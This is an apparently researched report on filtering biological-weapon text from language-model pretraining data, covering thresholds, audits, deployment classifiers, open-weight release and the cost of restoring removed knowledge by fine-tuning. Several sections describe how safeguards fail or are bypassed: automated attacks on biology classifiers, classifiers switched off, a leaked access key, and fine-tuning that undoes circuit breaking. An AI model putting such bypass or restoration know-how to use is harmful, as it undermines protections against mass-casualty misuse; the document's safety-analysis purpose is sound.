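Checking the filter against labels can't catch hazardous text that the labels' own definition leaves out. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for medical knowledge, while the target is text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may not look medical. Training a small model on the filtered corpus can expose this problem. If the model keeps improving at predicting hazardous text from an outside collection, and reviewers can't find hazardous documents in the corpus that would explain the improvement, the definition behind the labels is probably too narrow.

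### An audit before training

The most informative documents for checking a threshold are those that score close to it, since a small change in the threshold would reverse the decision about them. If missing a hazardous document is 1,000 times as bad as removing a harmless one, about 1 in 1,000 documents at the threshold should be hazardous. Suppose people read 3,000 documents from just below it and find 12 hazardous ones. Removing that band would prevent one miss for about every 250 false removals, which is well worth doing at this ratio, so the threshold is too high. If they read 3,000 from just above it and find none, the threshold is probably too low, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were hazardous.

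But a sample near the threshold leaves out documents with very low scores and documents that the keyword list passed without a score. Some of these may be dangerous, so the audit needs to include them too. Random reading is slow when hazards are rare, and a later section calculates how much of it a developer needs to put a limit on the leakage. A second classifier, trained on different labels, can find examples faster. The developer runs it on a random part of the corpus, and people read the documents that it scores high but the filter kept. These examples show what kinds of text the filter misses, but their number does not give a miss rate.

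Reviewers should not see the scores, which could sway their judgement, and two people should read each difficult document. The results should go in a table with a row for each source and language, because an average over the corpus could hide a language in which the filter hardly works. The table should have columns for documents removed, hazardous documents found among those kept, and benign documents found among those removed.

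The developer should then write down the decision in enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- the definition of "hazardous", and who or what supplied the labels
- the version of the classifier, the threshold, and the rule for long documents
- the assumed prevalence and cost ratio, with the reasons for them and the names of those who agreed to them
- the error rates that the audit found for each source and language
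- the size of the model, the way the developer plans to release it, and the later safeguards that the cost ratio takes for granted

With such a record, nobody has to guess a cost ratio from a bare number like 0.0105. When something changes, the record also shows which assumptions have failed.

### When to reopen the decision

A new data source can change both the prevalence of hazardous text and the kinds of text in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used the same classifier and a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but it removed 0.94% of the documents in the main corpus and 2.02% in the last phase of training, which contained many more scientific papers. The classifier removed about 11% of the documents that the keyword list flagged in the main corpus and 22% of those it flagged in the last phase. A jump like this means that the old audit no longer describes the corpus, but it does not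 prove that the threshold is wrong, because papers may really be more hazardous. The developer can see the jump as soon as the scores for the new source are ready.

A new classifier needs a new threshold even if its test results match the old one's. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes two classifiers of different sizes, trained to select factual documents for pretraining a language model. The two had similar test scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier rated highly improved the model's benchmark results, which showed that the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text. Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, but comparing two classifiers on a sample takes far less. If two hazard classifiers disagree about many documents near the threshold, the developer should repeat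 the audit before switching.

Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model may learn more from the same hazardous text that the filter misses. They also note that their labelling models were far more capable than the models they trained, and that developers of the largest models will find it harder to get labels from an even more capable model. To check whether larger models learn more from the missed text, the developer can train models of several sizes on filtered data and extend the trend in their loss on hazardous text. If the next size up predicts that text clearly better than the trend suggests, leakage that was tolerable for the smaller models may be too much for the larger one.

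A developer that plans to release the model's weights should reconsider the threshold even if every error rate stays the same, because it cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. If the recorded cost ratio relies on monitoring or input filters that run on the developer's own servers, it is too low for a model that other people will run themselves.

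## How later safeguards change the threshold

A missed document does harm only if later safeguards also fail. The earlier examples left these safeguards out of their cost ratios. A model that runs only on its developer's servers can have several. For example, Anthropic's 2025 plan for its Claude models combined classifiers that check conversations in real time, later monitoring, limits on access, and payments to people who report weaknesses. Users of an open-weight model can remove nearly all such safeguards, so the same filter may need a different threshold for each type of release.

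### Discounting the cost of a miss

Let R be the cost ratio the developer would use if there were no later safeguards, and let q be the share of the harm from missed documents that later safeguards prevent. Then

effective cost ratio = R × (1 − q)

In the invented corpus, threshold B is best for ratios from 600 to about 17,500, and C is best above that. If R is 20,000, later safeguards change the choice as follows.

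| Share of harm prevented (q) | Effective cost ratio | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000 | C |
| 10% | 18,000 | C |
| 50% | 10,000 | B |
| 95% | 1,000 | B |
| 99% | 200 | A |
| 99.95% | 10 | Remove nothing |

B is the best choice for any q between 12.5% and 97%, so a rough estimate of q is often enough. With 95% prevented, the developer can choose B and keep 7 million benign documents that C would discard. C is still the best choice if only 10% is prevented.

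The developer has to estimate q for misuse that draws on text the filter missed, because a safeguard's success there may be very different from its average over all harmful requests. The estimate also has to weight attempts by how much harm they could do. Suppose a safeguard stops 95 of every 100 attempts, but those 95 come from people with little chance of building a weapon and account for only 10% of the expected harm. Then q is 10%, and the developer should stay at C.

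### What deployment classifiers block

The best-documented later safeguard is the deployment classifier, a smaller model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the one on Claude Fable 5, a model that outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. When the classifier flags a biology request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none.

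Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most of them were legitimate. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier on a more detailed set of rules, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. The classifier also keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very likely benign, as a hazard filter with a low threshold does.

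The 85% is a relative figure, so it does not show what share of benign requests the classifier still blocks. It also does not give q. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally detects harmful and dual-use research requests, but a developer that sets its filter based on how strict a classifier is at launch should remember that the company may loosen that classifier while the model is in use.

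It is harder to establish how well such classifiers resist determined attackers. From April to September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system then tried the same eight test questions on three generations of classifiers. It matched or beat the best human result in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The company can use the system to find weaknesses before attackers do, but attackers may get similar tools, and a value of q based on human testers' results could soon be too high. The roadmap states that Anthropic "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

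A deployment classifier can also reduce the cost of a false removal. If it blocks professional virology anyway, a model that knows less virology is a smaller loss to its users. In the earlier example with R at 1,000, a virology paper's weight of 100 gave a threshold of 0.09. Suppose a classifier now blocks 90% of the legitimate specialist use that made up 99 of that weight. The weight falls to 10.9, and the threshold becomes

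10.9 ÷ (10.9 + 1,000 × (1 − q))

The threshold rises to 0.18 if the classifier prevents 95% of the harm, but falls to 0.012, well below where it started, if the classifier prevents only 10%. A classifier that blocks much legitimate work but little serious misuse is therefore a reason to filter the pretraining data more strictly. This changes if the developer gives vetted researchers access without the classifier, because the papers then regain much of their value.

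### When both safeguards overlook the same text

The discount is simplest when the filter and the deployment classifier fail independently. They may not, because developers can build both from the same definition of harm. Anthropic trains its deployed classifiers on examples based on a written set of rules, and the filter Chen and colleagues tested there was also a classifier trained on labelled examples. If a developer labelled its pretraining documents by the rules it uses for conversations, both would miss any dangerous subject the rules left out.

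Suppose the deployment classifier stops 95% of misuse that draws on ordinary hazardous documents but only 5% of misuse that draws on an unusual kind missing from its training examples. Of the 10,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus, 472 are of the unusual kind. The filter was trained on examples similar to the classifier's, so at threshold B it misses all 472, along with 28 ordinary ones.

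| Documents behind the misuse | Share of misuse stopped | Effective ratio if R is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 hazardous documents | 91% | about 1,850 |
| The 500 that the filter misses | 10% | about 18,000 |

The classifier scores 10% on the hazardous documents that the filter misses, which supports C. A developer who tested it on a representative sample of hazardous material would measure 91% and choose B, because that sample includes the material on which the classifier does well, most of which the filter has already removed.

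The overlap is probably smaller in practice than in this example, because a filter is applied to each document by itself, while a deployment classifier is applied to a conversation, which may show what the user is trying to do. To measure the overlap, a developer can take hazardous documents that the audit found among those the filter kept, have biosecurity staff write questions that those documents answer, and count how many of the questions the deployment classifier stops. To choose between B and C, the developer should use documents that C would remove and B would keep.

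Even a small test can be informative. With R at 20,000, the developer only has to know whether q is above 12.5%. If q were exactly 12.5%, the classifier would stop four or more of ten such questions less than 3% of the time, so stopping four is fairly good evidence for B. Some of the questions should come from people trying to get past the classifier, since straightforward questions alone would make q look too high.

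When the test shows a shared blind spot, lowering the threshold helps only if the overlooked documents score just below it. Otherwise the developer needs a second classifier based on a different definition, or labels from people who did not write the original definition.

### When a safeguard is switched off

A safeguard can also fail because it is not running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a long gap of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, mostly vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody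 reviewed the traffic at the time.

Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the review would have caught any serious attempt, it is unlikely that as many as 1 in 10,000 of these contractors made one, because the review would then have found about five. The result doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in a million, which could still matter for a catastrophic weapon.

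The company also concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web describes another issue on the same platforms, where a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the blocking biology classifiers.

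The discount can allow for such gaps. Let a be the share of expected misuse that reaches the model while the safeguard is off, and f the share that gets through when it is on. Then

1 − q = a + (1 − a) × f

With R at 20,000 and f at 5%, a gap of 5% raises the effective ratio from 1,000 to 1,950, and B is still the best threshold. For a developer who considers a miss ten times as bad, R is 200,000, and the same gap raises the effective ratio from 10,000 to 19,500, which changes the best threshold from B to C.

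The share of traffic without classifiers is a poor estimate of a, because attackers may look for the gap. Anthropic says that someone intent on misuse could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had gone around them instead. A filter doesn't have this weakness, because if a model never learned something, every copy lacks it, including one that an employee runs with the wrong setting or a thief runs on another computer.

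### When users can remove the safeguards

For an open-weight model, q is close to zero for any safeguard outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that refusal training and input filters can plausibly protect a model only when users reach it through interfaces the developer monitors. A developer with R at 20,000 might therefore choose B for a model on its own servers and C for one whose weights it releases.

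Some safeguards stay with the model wherever it is run because they change its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these safeguards. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. It suppressed answers slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but slightly worse on cloze questions.

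The two safeguards differed much more when the team fine-tuned the models, which means training them further. One set of training text was 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the models protected by circuit breaking alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking without intending to.

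Filtering has a different weakness, which is that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. The team used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to write questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who has the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered models answered well, much like unfiltered ones, but filtered models with circuit breaking did not answer well. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone, and did about as well on other tests. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

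These results support using both safeguards, since each covers a failure of the other. They justify only a small reduction in the harm assigned to a miss in an open-weight model, because anyone able to fine-tune the model can remove the circuit breaking and still benefit from whatever the filter missed. The reduction is larger for users who run the model as downloaded, provided that the circuit-breaking examples include the kinds of text the filter misses.

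The result with supplied abstracts also directly affects how much harm a miss does. If an attacker already has a paper and can put it in the prompt, it hardly matters whether the model learned the paper in training. O'Brien and colleagues add that when the attacker relies on a search tool to find the paper, the model adds little help, because the attacker could have used the same tool without it. A miss matters most when the model learns something from it that the attacker could not have found or would not have known to look for.

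### The price of restoring removed knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, published their study of protein models in October 2026. For the largest model, the restoration mentioned earlier took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The team counted a model as restored once it predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered one.

Larger models took more compute to restore. Restoring a model of 650 million parameters took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), while restoring the largest took 14 to 24. The team had expected larger models to need less data to recover because they learn faster, which they did, but they had also lost more. If this trend continues, the compute required might become a real obstacle for much larger models, though the team trained only one model for each size and filter.

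Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the language-model filter built by O'Brien and colleagues, the most durable safeguard yet tested on an open-weight model. They treat the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance and estimate that one such run would cost about $50.

Neither price includes the cost of data. For proteins this makes little difference, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Text on weapons is harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand, so good data may be the main obstacle. The papers they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They infer that a suitable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that a collection of truly dangerous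 text might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good the collection has to be.

A filtered model may regain some knowledge without the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in one set of viral tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filter still made a difference. Scale AI also warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

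### Whether a stricter filter is still worth it

These findings support two opposing arguments about open-weight models. One is that weak later safeguards leave the effective cost ratio close to R, so the filter should be stricter. The other is that a stricter filter achieves little, because anyone with $80 and the right data can restore what it removed.

Both effects fit into the same formula. If an attacker would restore the missing knowledge or put it in the prompt, one more miss makes no difference to the harm that person does. Let r be the share of expected harm that comes from such attackers. Then

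effective cost ratio = R × (1 − q) × (1 − r)

Easy recovery therefore has the same effect on the threshold as a good later safeguard, but only because the harm happens at any threshold, whereas a safeguard prevents it. An open-weight developer with R at 20,000 and no later safeguards should choose C if r is 10%, because the effective ratio is 18,000. If r is 60%, the ratio is 8,000 and B is better, because C would discard more benign documents to protect against only the other 40% of the harm.

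Whether r is large depends on what attackers can do and what they can obtain.

| | Removed text is easy to collect | Removed text is hard to collect |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker can fine-tune a model** | A stricter filter achieves almost nothing | A stricter filter makes the attacker collect more text |
| **Attacker cannot fine-tune a model** | A stricter filter helps if the attacker doesn't know what to look for | A stricter filter achieves the most |

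The case for strict filtering is strongest in the lower right cell. A novice who downloads a model and asks it questions gets only what the model has learned. The difficulty of collecting text also matters more than it might seem. Most of what a filter removes from a web corpus was already public, but an attacker lacks the knowledge of which documents matter and the time to find them, and a model that has learned from those documents removes the need for either.

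Skilled attackers weaken the case. According to CBS News, Anthropic blocked the scientists from Claude, but they presumably knew their field's literature well enough to find many papers themselves. Biologists aren't taught to train language models, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may be unable to fine-tune one. That barrier is getting lower, though, because AI coding agents can now set up a training run for someone who has never done it.

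The protein study also gives a reason to doubt how much extra filtering achieves, even before anyone tries to reverse it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as much data made the loss of viral knowledge only 1.6 times as large. The broad filter was still worthwhile for proteins, because the difference grew with model size and performance on other proteins hardly changed. A broad filter on text would usually do more harm to performance on other topics.

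The recovery argument is weaker if the developer thinks a miss is extremely harmful. With R at 200,000, C remains best until people who can restore the knowledge account for more than 91% of the expected harm. At that point, a developer who believes its own estimate should question whether to release the model, because the filter cannot reduce most of the harm and the choice between B and C affects only the remainder. Maiwald and colleagues similarly suggest controlling access to protein models or to the dangerous data. Controlling the data would also make filtering more useful, because their models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well.

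For a model on the developer's own servers, r is usually smaller because users cannot change the parameters freely and a dangerous paper in a prompt passes through the deployment classifier. The main uncertainty for such a model is q.

### Training against part of the removed text

A developer might avoid part of this dispute by making the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, published in November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as their proxy domain and removed the documents that scored highest for it until 20% of all tokens were gone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on removed documents from the top 5%, training the model to predict them less accurately. They call this suppression.

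They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many training tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size (parameters) | Filter alone | Filter and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
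| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Applying a standard unlearning method to the largest filtered model after training raised the requirement only to 0.15 million tokens, and filtering single tokens instead of documents raised it to 0.23 million. Suppression left the largest model slightly worse at general knowledge and biology than document filtering did, but better at biology than token filtering did. The growing ratio is encouraging, but the team used a gentler suppression setting for the largest model and pretrained each model only once.

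In absolute terms, both models needed little text to recover. The filtered model needed about one novel's worth, and the suppressed model needed about twenty novels' worth, or 0.01% of its pretraining tokens. The computation would cost almost nothing in either case. Part of this quick recovery probably came from learning the style of medical papers, since the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one on medical questions throughout the fine-tuning.

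The 20-fold increase in the data an attacker needs matters more if those data are hard to find. At 1,000 tokens per document, an attacker would need about 2,100 suitable documents instead of 100. Anyone can download that many medical documents in minutes, but for a weapon on which little has been written, finding 2,000 useful documents could be far harder than finding 100. A developer could then assume a smaller r, which raises the effective cost ratio and strengthens the case for C. However, suppression also made the models worse on medical text they had not been trained against, so it may reduce the harm from each miss, which would lower the ratio. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the number of misses, so the size of this effect is unknown.

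The threshold for suppression should be higher than the filter's. If the filter removes a benign document by mistake, the model only misses the chance to train on it. If the developer also uses that document for suppression, the model learns to predict it badly, which can damage related knowledge. Leaving a hazardous document out of suppression does less harm, since the filter has already removed it from the training data.

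This was easy for medicine because medical text was so common in the corpus that it made up most of the top 5%. In the invented corpus, even threshold A removes about 12 benign documents for every hazardous one, so a developer who trained against everything above A would mostly be suppressing harmless science. For a rare hazard, experts would first have to check the documents by hand, which is feasible for a few thousand but not for the 108,000 that A removes.

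## Whether an acceptable level of leakage can be stated and justified

Unless a developer discards the whole corpus, some hazardous text will probably get past the filter. A developer who trains on the filtered corpus has accepted some leakage, even if nobody chose the amount. To call that amount acceptable, the developer should be able to write down a limit that someone else could apply, which is easy. Someone should also be able to check that the corpus meets the limit, which takes an enormous amount of reading. Finally, the developer should be able to defend the limit to the people who would suffer if it were too loose, and people who study AI risk disagree about how to do that.

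### Writing the limit down

A complete statement of acceptable leakage has six parts. "The filter removes 99% of hazardous text" does not set a limit on leakage, because it doesn't specify what counted as hazardous, how many documents make up the other 1%, or how sure the developer is.

| Part | Invented example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Working protocols for making viruses that could cause an epidemic | The developer can meet the limit by changing the definition |
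| Count or rate | At most 100 documents in the corpus | Nobody knows how much text the model could learn from |
| Confidence | 95%, from a random sample of kept documents | A lucky sample looks the same as a clean corpus |
| Model size | Up to 10 billion parameters | A larger model may learn more from the same text |
| Release plan | Open weights | The limit may rely on control that the developer has given up |
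| Other safeguards assumed | None | Readers cannot tell how much harm the filter alone has to prevent |

The example uses a count because a rate can fall while the danger stays the same. In the invented corpus, threshold A leaves about 20 hazardous documents per million kept, B leaves 5 and C leaves 1.1. If the developer kept threshold B and added 100 million recipes, the rate would fall from 5 per million to 2.5, but the corpus would still contain the same 500 hazardous documents. Documents also differ in severity, so a developer might set a separate, lower limit for the worst protocols.

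### Checking it

Suppose the limit is one hazardous document per million kept, and reviewers read n kept documents chosen at random. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of finding no hazardous document would be 0.999999^n. This falls to 5% when

n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999999 ≈ 3.0 million

The developer can therefore claim the limit with 95% confidence only after people have read about three million documents without finding a hazardous one. At a minute per document, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Testing a 1% cap on the miss rate would take about as much reading, because people would also have to check about three million documents to collect enough hazardous ones at random.

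A corpus that meets the limit will often fail this test. If the true rate were half the limit, reviewers would still find at least one hazardous document 78% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit, or roughly seven documents in the 92 million that C keeps. The developer can decide in advance to allow one find, but the sample must then grow to 4.7 million documents.

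Showing that a corpus breaks the limit takes much less review. Threshold B leaves 5 hazardous documents per million, so reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding one within about 600,000 documents.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every hazardous document they read. If they recognise only 80% and find none in a sample of three million, the sample supports a limit of 1.25 per million. A language model could do the first reading. At 1,000 tokens per document, it would process 3 billion tokens, far fewer than pretraining does. But the developer would need to know what share of hazardous documents the model recognises, and measuring this requires examples of the kind the filter misses, which the developer has not found.

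Another way to save work is targeted sampling, in which people read the documents most likely to be hazardous. Suppose they read the million kept documents that scored closest to threshold C and removed every hazardous one. This could prevent many misses, and it would show what kinds of text the filter overlooks. But it would hardly reduce the reading needed to prove that the limit is met. The other 91 million documents could still contain more hazardous text than the limit allows, and ruling that out would take a random sample of 2.96 million documents instead of 3.0 million.

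The saving is large only if the developer assumes that all low-scoring documents are harmless. Reading about 33,000 documents chosen at random from the million with the highest scores would then be enough. But the audit was supposed to test that assumption, because a hazardous protocol in unfamiliar wording can get a very low score.

A second detector can also help estimate the total number of hazardous documents in the corpus, using the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the filter catches 9,500 hazardous documents, a separately built detector catches 8,640, and 8,550 of these are caught by both. If the two work independently, the corpus held about 9,500 × 8,640 ÷ 8,550, or 9,600, hazardous documents, and the filter missed about 100. If there are another 400 that neither can detect, the filter missed about 500, but the three counts would be the same.

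Published audits often measure precision rather than leakage, as did the reviews of removed documents described earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes a safety classifier that scored documents from a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens. A check of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including source code and safety data sheets.

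For the largest corpora, a random sample of three million documents is too small. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a limit of 100 hazardous ones is a rate of one per 100 million, and the sample would have to contain 300 million.

### Working back from a tolerated harm

In aviation and nuclear power, regulators often decide first how much harm to tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose doing the same for AI. Their risk thresholds set limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be, and developers would use them to help decide which model abilities call for more safeguards. The paper does not discuss leakage, but a developer could extend its method by asking how many missed documents would raise the risk to the tolerated level.

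The level of leakage a developer can justify depends heavily on which precedent it follows. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators therefore also limit the chance of a single accident that kills many people. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treat one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable.

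Take the looser British figure, one in 10,000 a year, as the most that an open-weight model with no later safeguards may add to the risk of an epidemic. Righetti's estimate, described earlier, was that AI could raise the yearly chance of one from 0.15% to about 1%, a rise of 0.85 percentage points. Assume that 30% of this rise would come from the 10,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus, and the rest from harmless text and other sources. If damage rises in proportion to the number of misses, then

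tolerated misses = (0.0001 × 10,000) ÷ (0.0085 × 0.3) ≈ 390

That would rule out B, which misses 500, and allow C, which misses 100.

The two inputs in the denominator are very uncertain. Suppose the first could be ten times too high or too low, the second three times, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of the two factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

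combined factor = 10^√((log₁₀ 10)² + (log₁₀ 3)²) ≈ 13

The 90% range for the tolerated number is then about 31 to 5,000. Other assumptions matter even more.

| Assumptions | Tolerated misses |
|---|---|
| As above | 390 (90% range 31 to 5,000) |
| Tolerated risk of one in a million | 4 (0.3 to 50) |
| Saturating damage curve from the earlier example | 4 |
| No damage below 1,000 misses | 999 |

A developer who wants 95% confidence of staying within the tolerated risk has to use the bottom of the range, 31, which also rules out C. The top of the range would allow A. With a tolerated risk of one in a million, no threshold in the example is good enough for an open-weight model. If later safeguards prevented 99% of the harm, the limit would return to about 390, so a leakage statement has to name those safeguards.

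The calculation is also easy to manipulate. A developer who preferred B could raise the limit to about 590 by lowering the assumed share from 30% to 20%. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds create an incentive for low estimates, and suggest that regulators verify the estimates or have different assessors estimate each step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model crosses them, but two honest evaluators could easily disagree here about whether the share is 20% or 30%.

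Another difficulty is that the limit covers only one developer. If ten developers each add one in 10,000 to the yearly risk, together they add one in 1,000. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. When companies judge each model by the risk it adds to a shifting baseline, total risk can grow without any single step looking large.

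Koessler and colleagues conclude that, while estimates remain this unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. That seems right for leakage, because the calculation can show that a limit is far too loose for the harm a developer says it will tolerate, but it can't justify choosing 390 over 100.

### Reducing leakage until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety regulation takes another approach, requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends this principle for advanced AI. It argues that pretraining corpora are too large for developers to remove all text relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,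 so developers should reduce the risk in documented steps and a named "risk owner" should decide whether to accept what remains.

They do not apply the rule to a filter's threshold, but the earlier cost ratios make it simple to do so. Suppose a miss is as bad as 5,000 false removals. Moving from B to C removes about 17,500 benign documents for each further hazardous one, so the loss is 3.5 times the benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would stop at B. Under ALARP, the developer must go on to C unless a loss of 3.5 times the benefit is "grossly" disproportionate. The developer could stay at B if the regulator set the line at three times the benefit, but would have to choose C if the line were ten times. The loss from discarding the whole corpus would be 184 times the benefit, which nearly anyone would call grossly disproportionate.

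ALARP also requires the developer to consider measures other than moving the threshold. In an earlier example, running a second, independent classifier alongside B cut the misses from 500 to 50 and added about 2 million false removals, or about 4,400 for each additional catch. Avoiding a miss is worth 5,000 false removals, so the developer should add the second classifier before debating C. Under a fixed limit of 500 misses, B alone would have been acceptable, and the developer would have had no reason to consider a second classifier.

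The developer can explain this rule to the public more easily than a number that could be off by a factor of thirteen in either direction. It can show which measures it took, which it rejected and the cost of each. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation.

The opposite worry is more serious here: the cheapest practicable filter might still leave a danger that no one should accept, even if the developer has done what is reasonable. Many industries therefore use ALARP only below a fixed level of risk, above which a company may not proceed, whatever the cost. The developer would have to set that level using a calculation like the one above, with the same uncertainty. ALARP does not solve the problem of extreme harms either, although Feakins and colleagues suggest that it eases the difficulty of a small chance of existential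 catastrophe, where the severity appears infinite. No finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

### Limiting what the model can do

Most developers avoid stating an acceptable level of leakage by setting limits on the finished model instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, capability thresholds are the usual test of acceptable risk in advanced AI. Under this test, leakage matters only through its effect on what the model can do. If the model cannot do the dangerous task, the developer does not need to justify the number of hazardous documents it was trained on.

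OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a clear example. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known biological threats. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and perform as well as possible on biological tasks, as a well-funded attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes the attacker has a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach High. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biological tests.

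One result from that work supports judging the model instead of the data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for an earlier model, o4-mini. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, their biology scores differed by about as much as their general abilities would predict. Under a rule about the amount of biology text, the halving would have counted as a success, although it had no substantial effect on what the model could do. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hazard filter, which removed different text.

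Testing the model can also reveal dangers that no leakage limit would prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless documents that a filter rightly keeps. If they can, a model trained on a corpus with no hazardous text could still be dangerous, and only testing the model would show it.

But the test comes after the developer has paid for the training run, and it can miss an ability that the testers failed to bring out. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), outside experts made 22 recommendations about OpenAI's method. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. It added a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols and updated an outdated virology test, so the first version had gaps. Once an open-weight model has been released, it is too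 late to fix any gap that someone discovers.

Feakins and colleagues object to relying on late tests at all. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it did not crash when tested. By the same reasoning, a developer should be able to explain why its model lacks a dangerous ability. A low leakage figure would be part of that explanation and would give some protection if the capability test turned out to be weak.

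A developer could use both kinds of limit together. It could set the capability limit first, train small models on corpora with different amounts of leakage, and use the results to choose a filter that should keep the full model well below that limit. The final test would check this prediction. If the prediction failed, the developer would learn that its leakage limit was wrong for a model of that size.

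### Refusing to give a number

A more sceptical position is that nobody can defend any limit while the effect of small amounts of text on future models is unknown. Shilov and colleagues come close to this when they argue that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little mislabelled text could produce dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and lists as an open question how much data, and of what quality, it takes to teach a dangerous skill. Neither paper says outright that every limit is indefensible, but someone who accepts both could reasonably conclude it.

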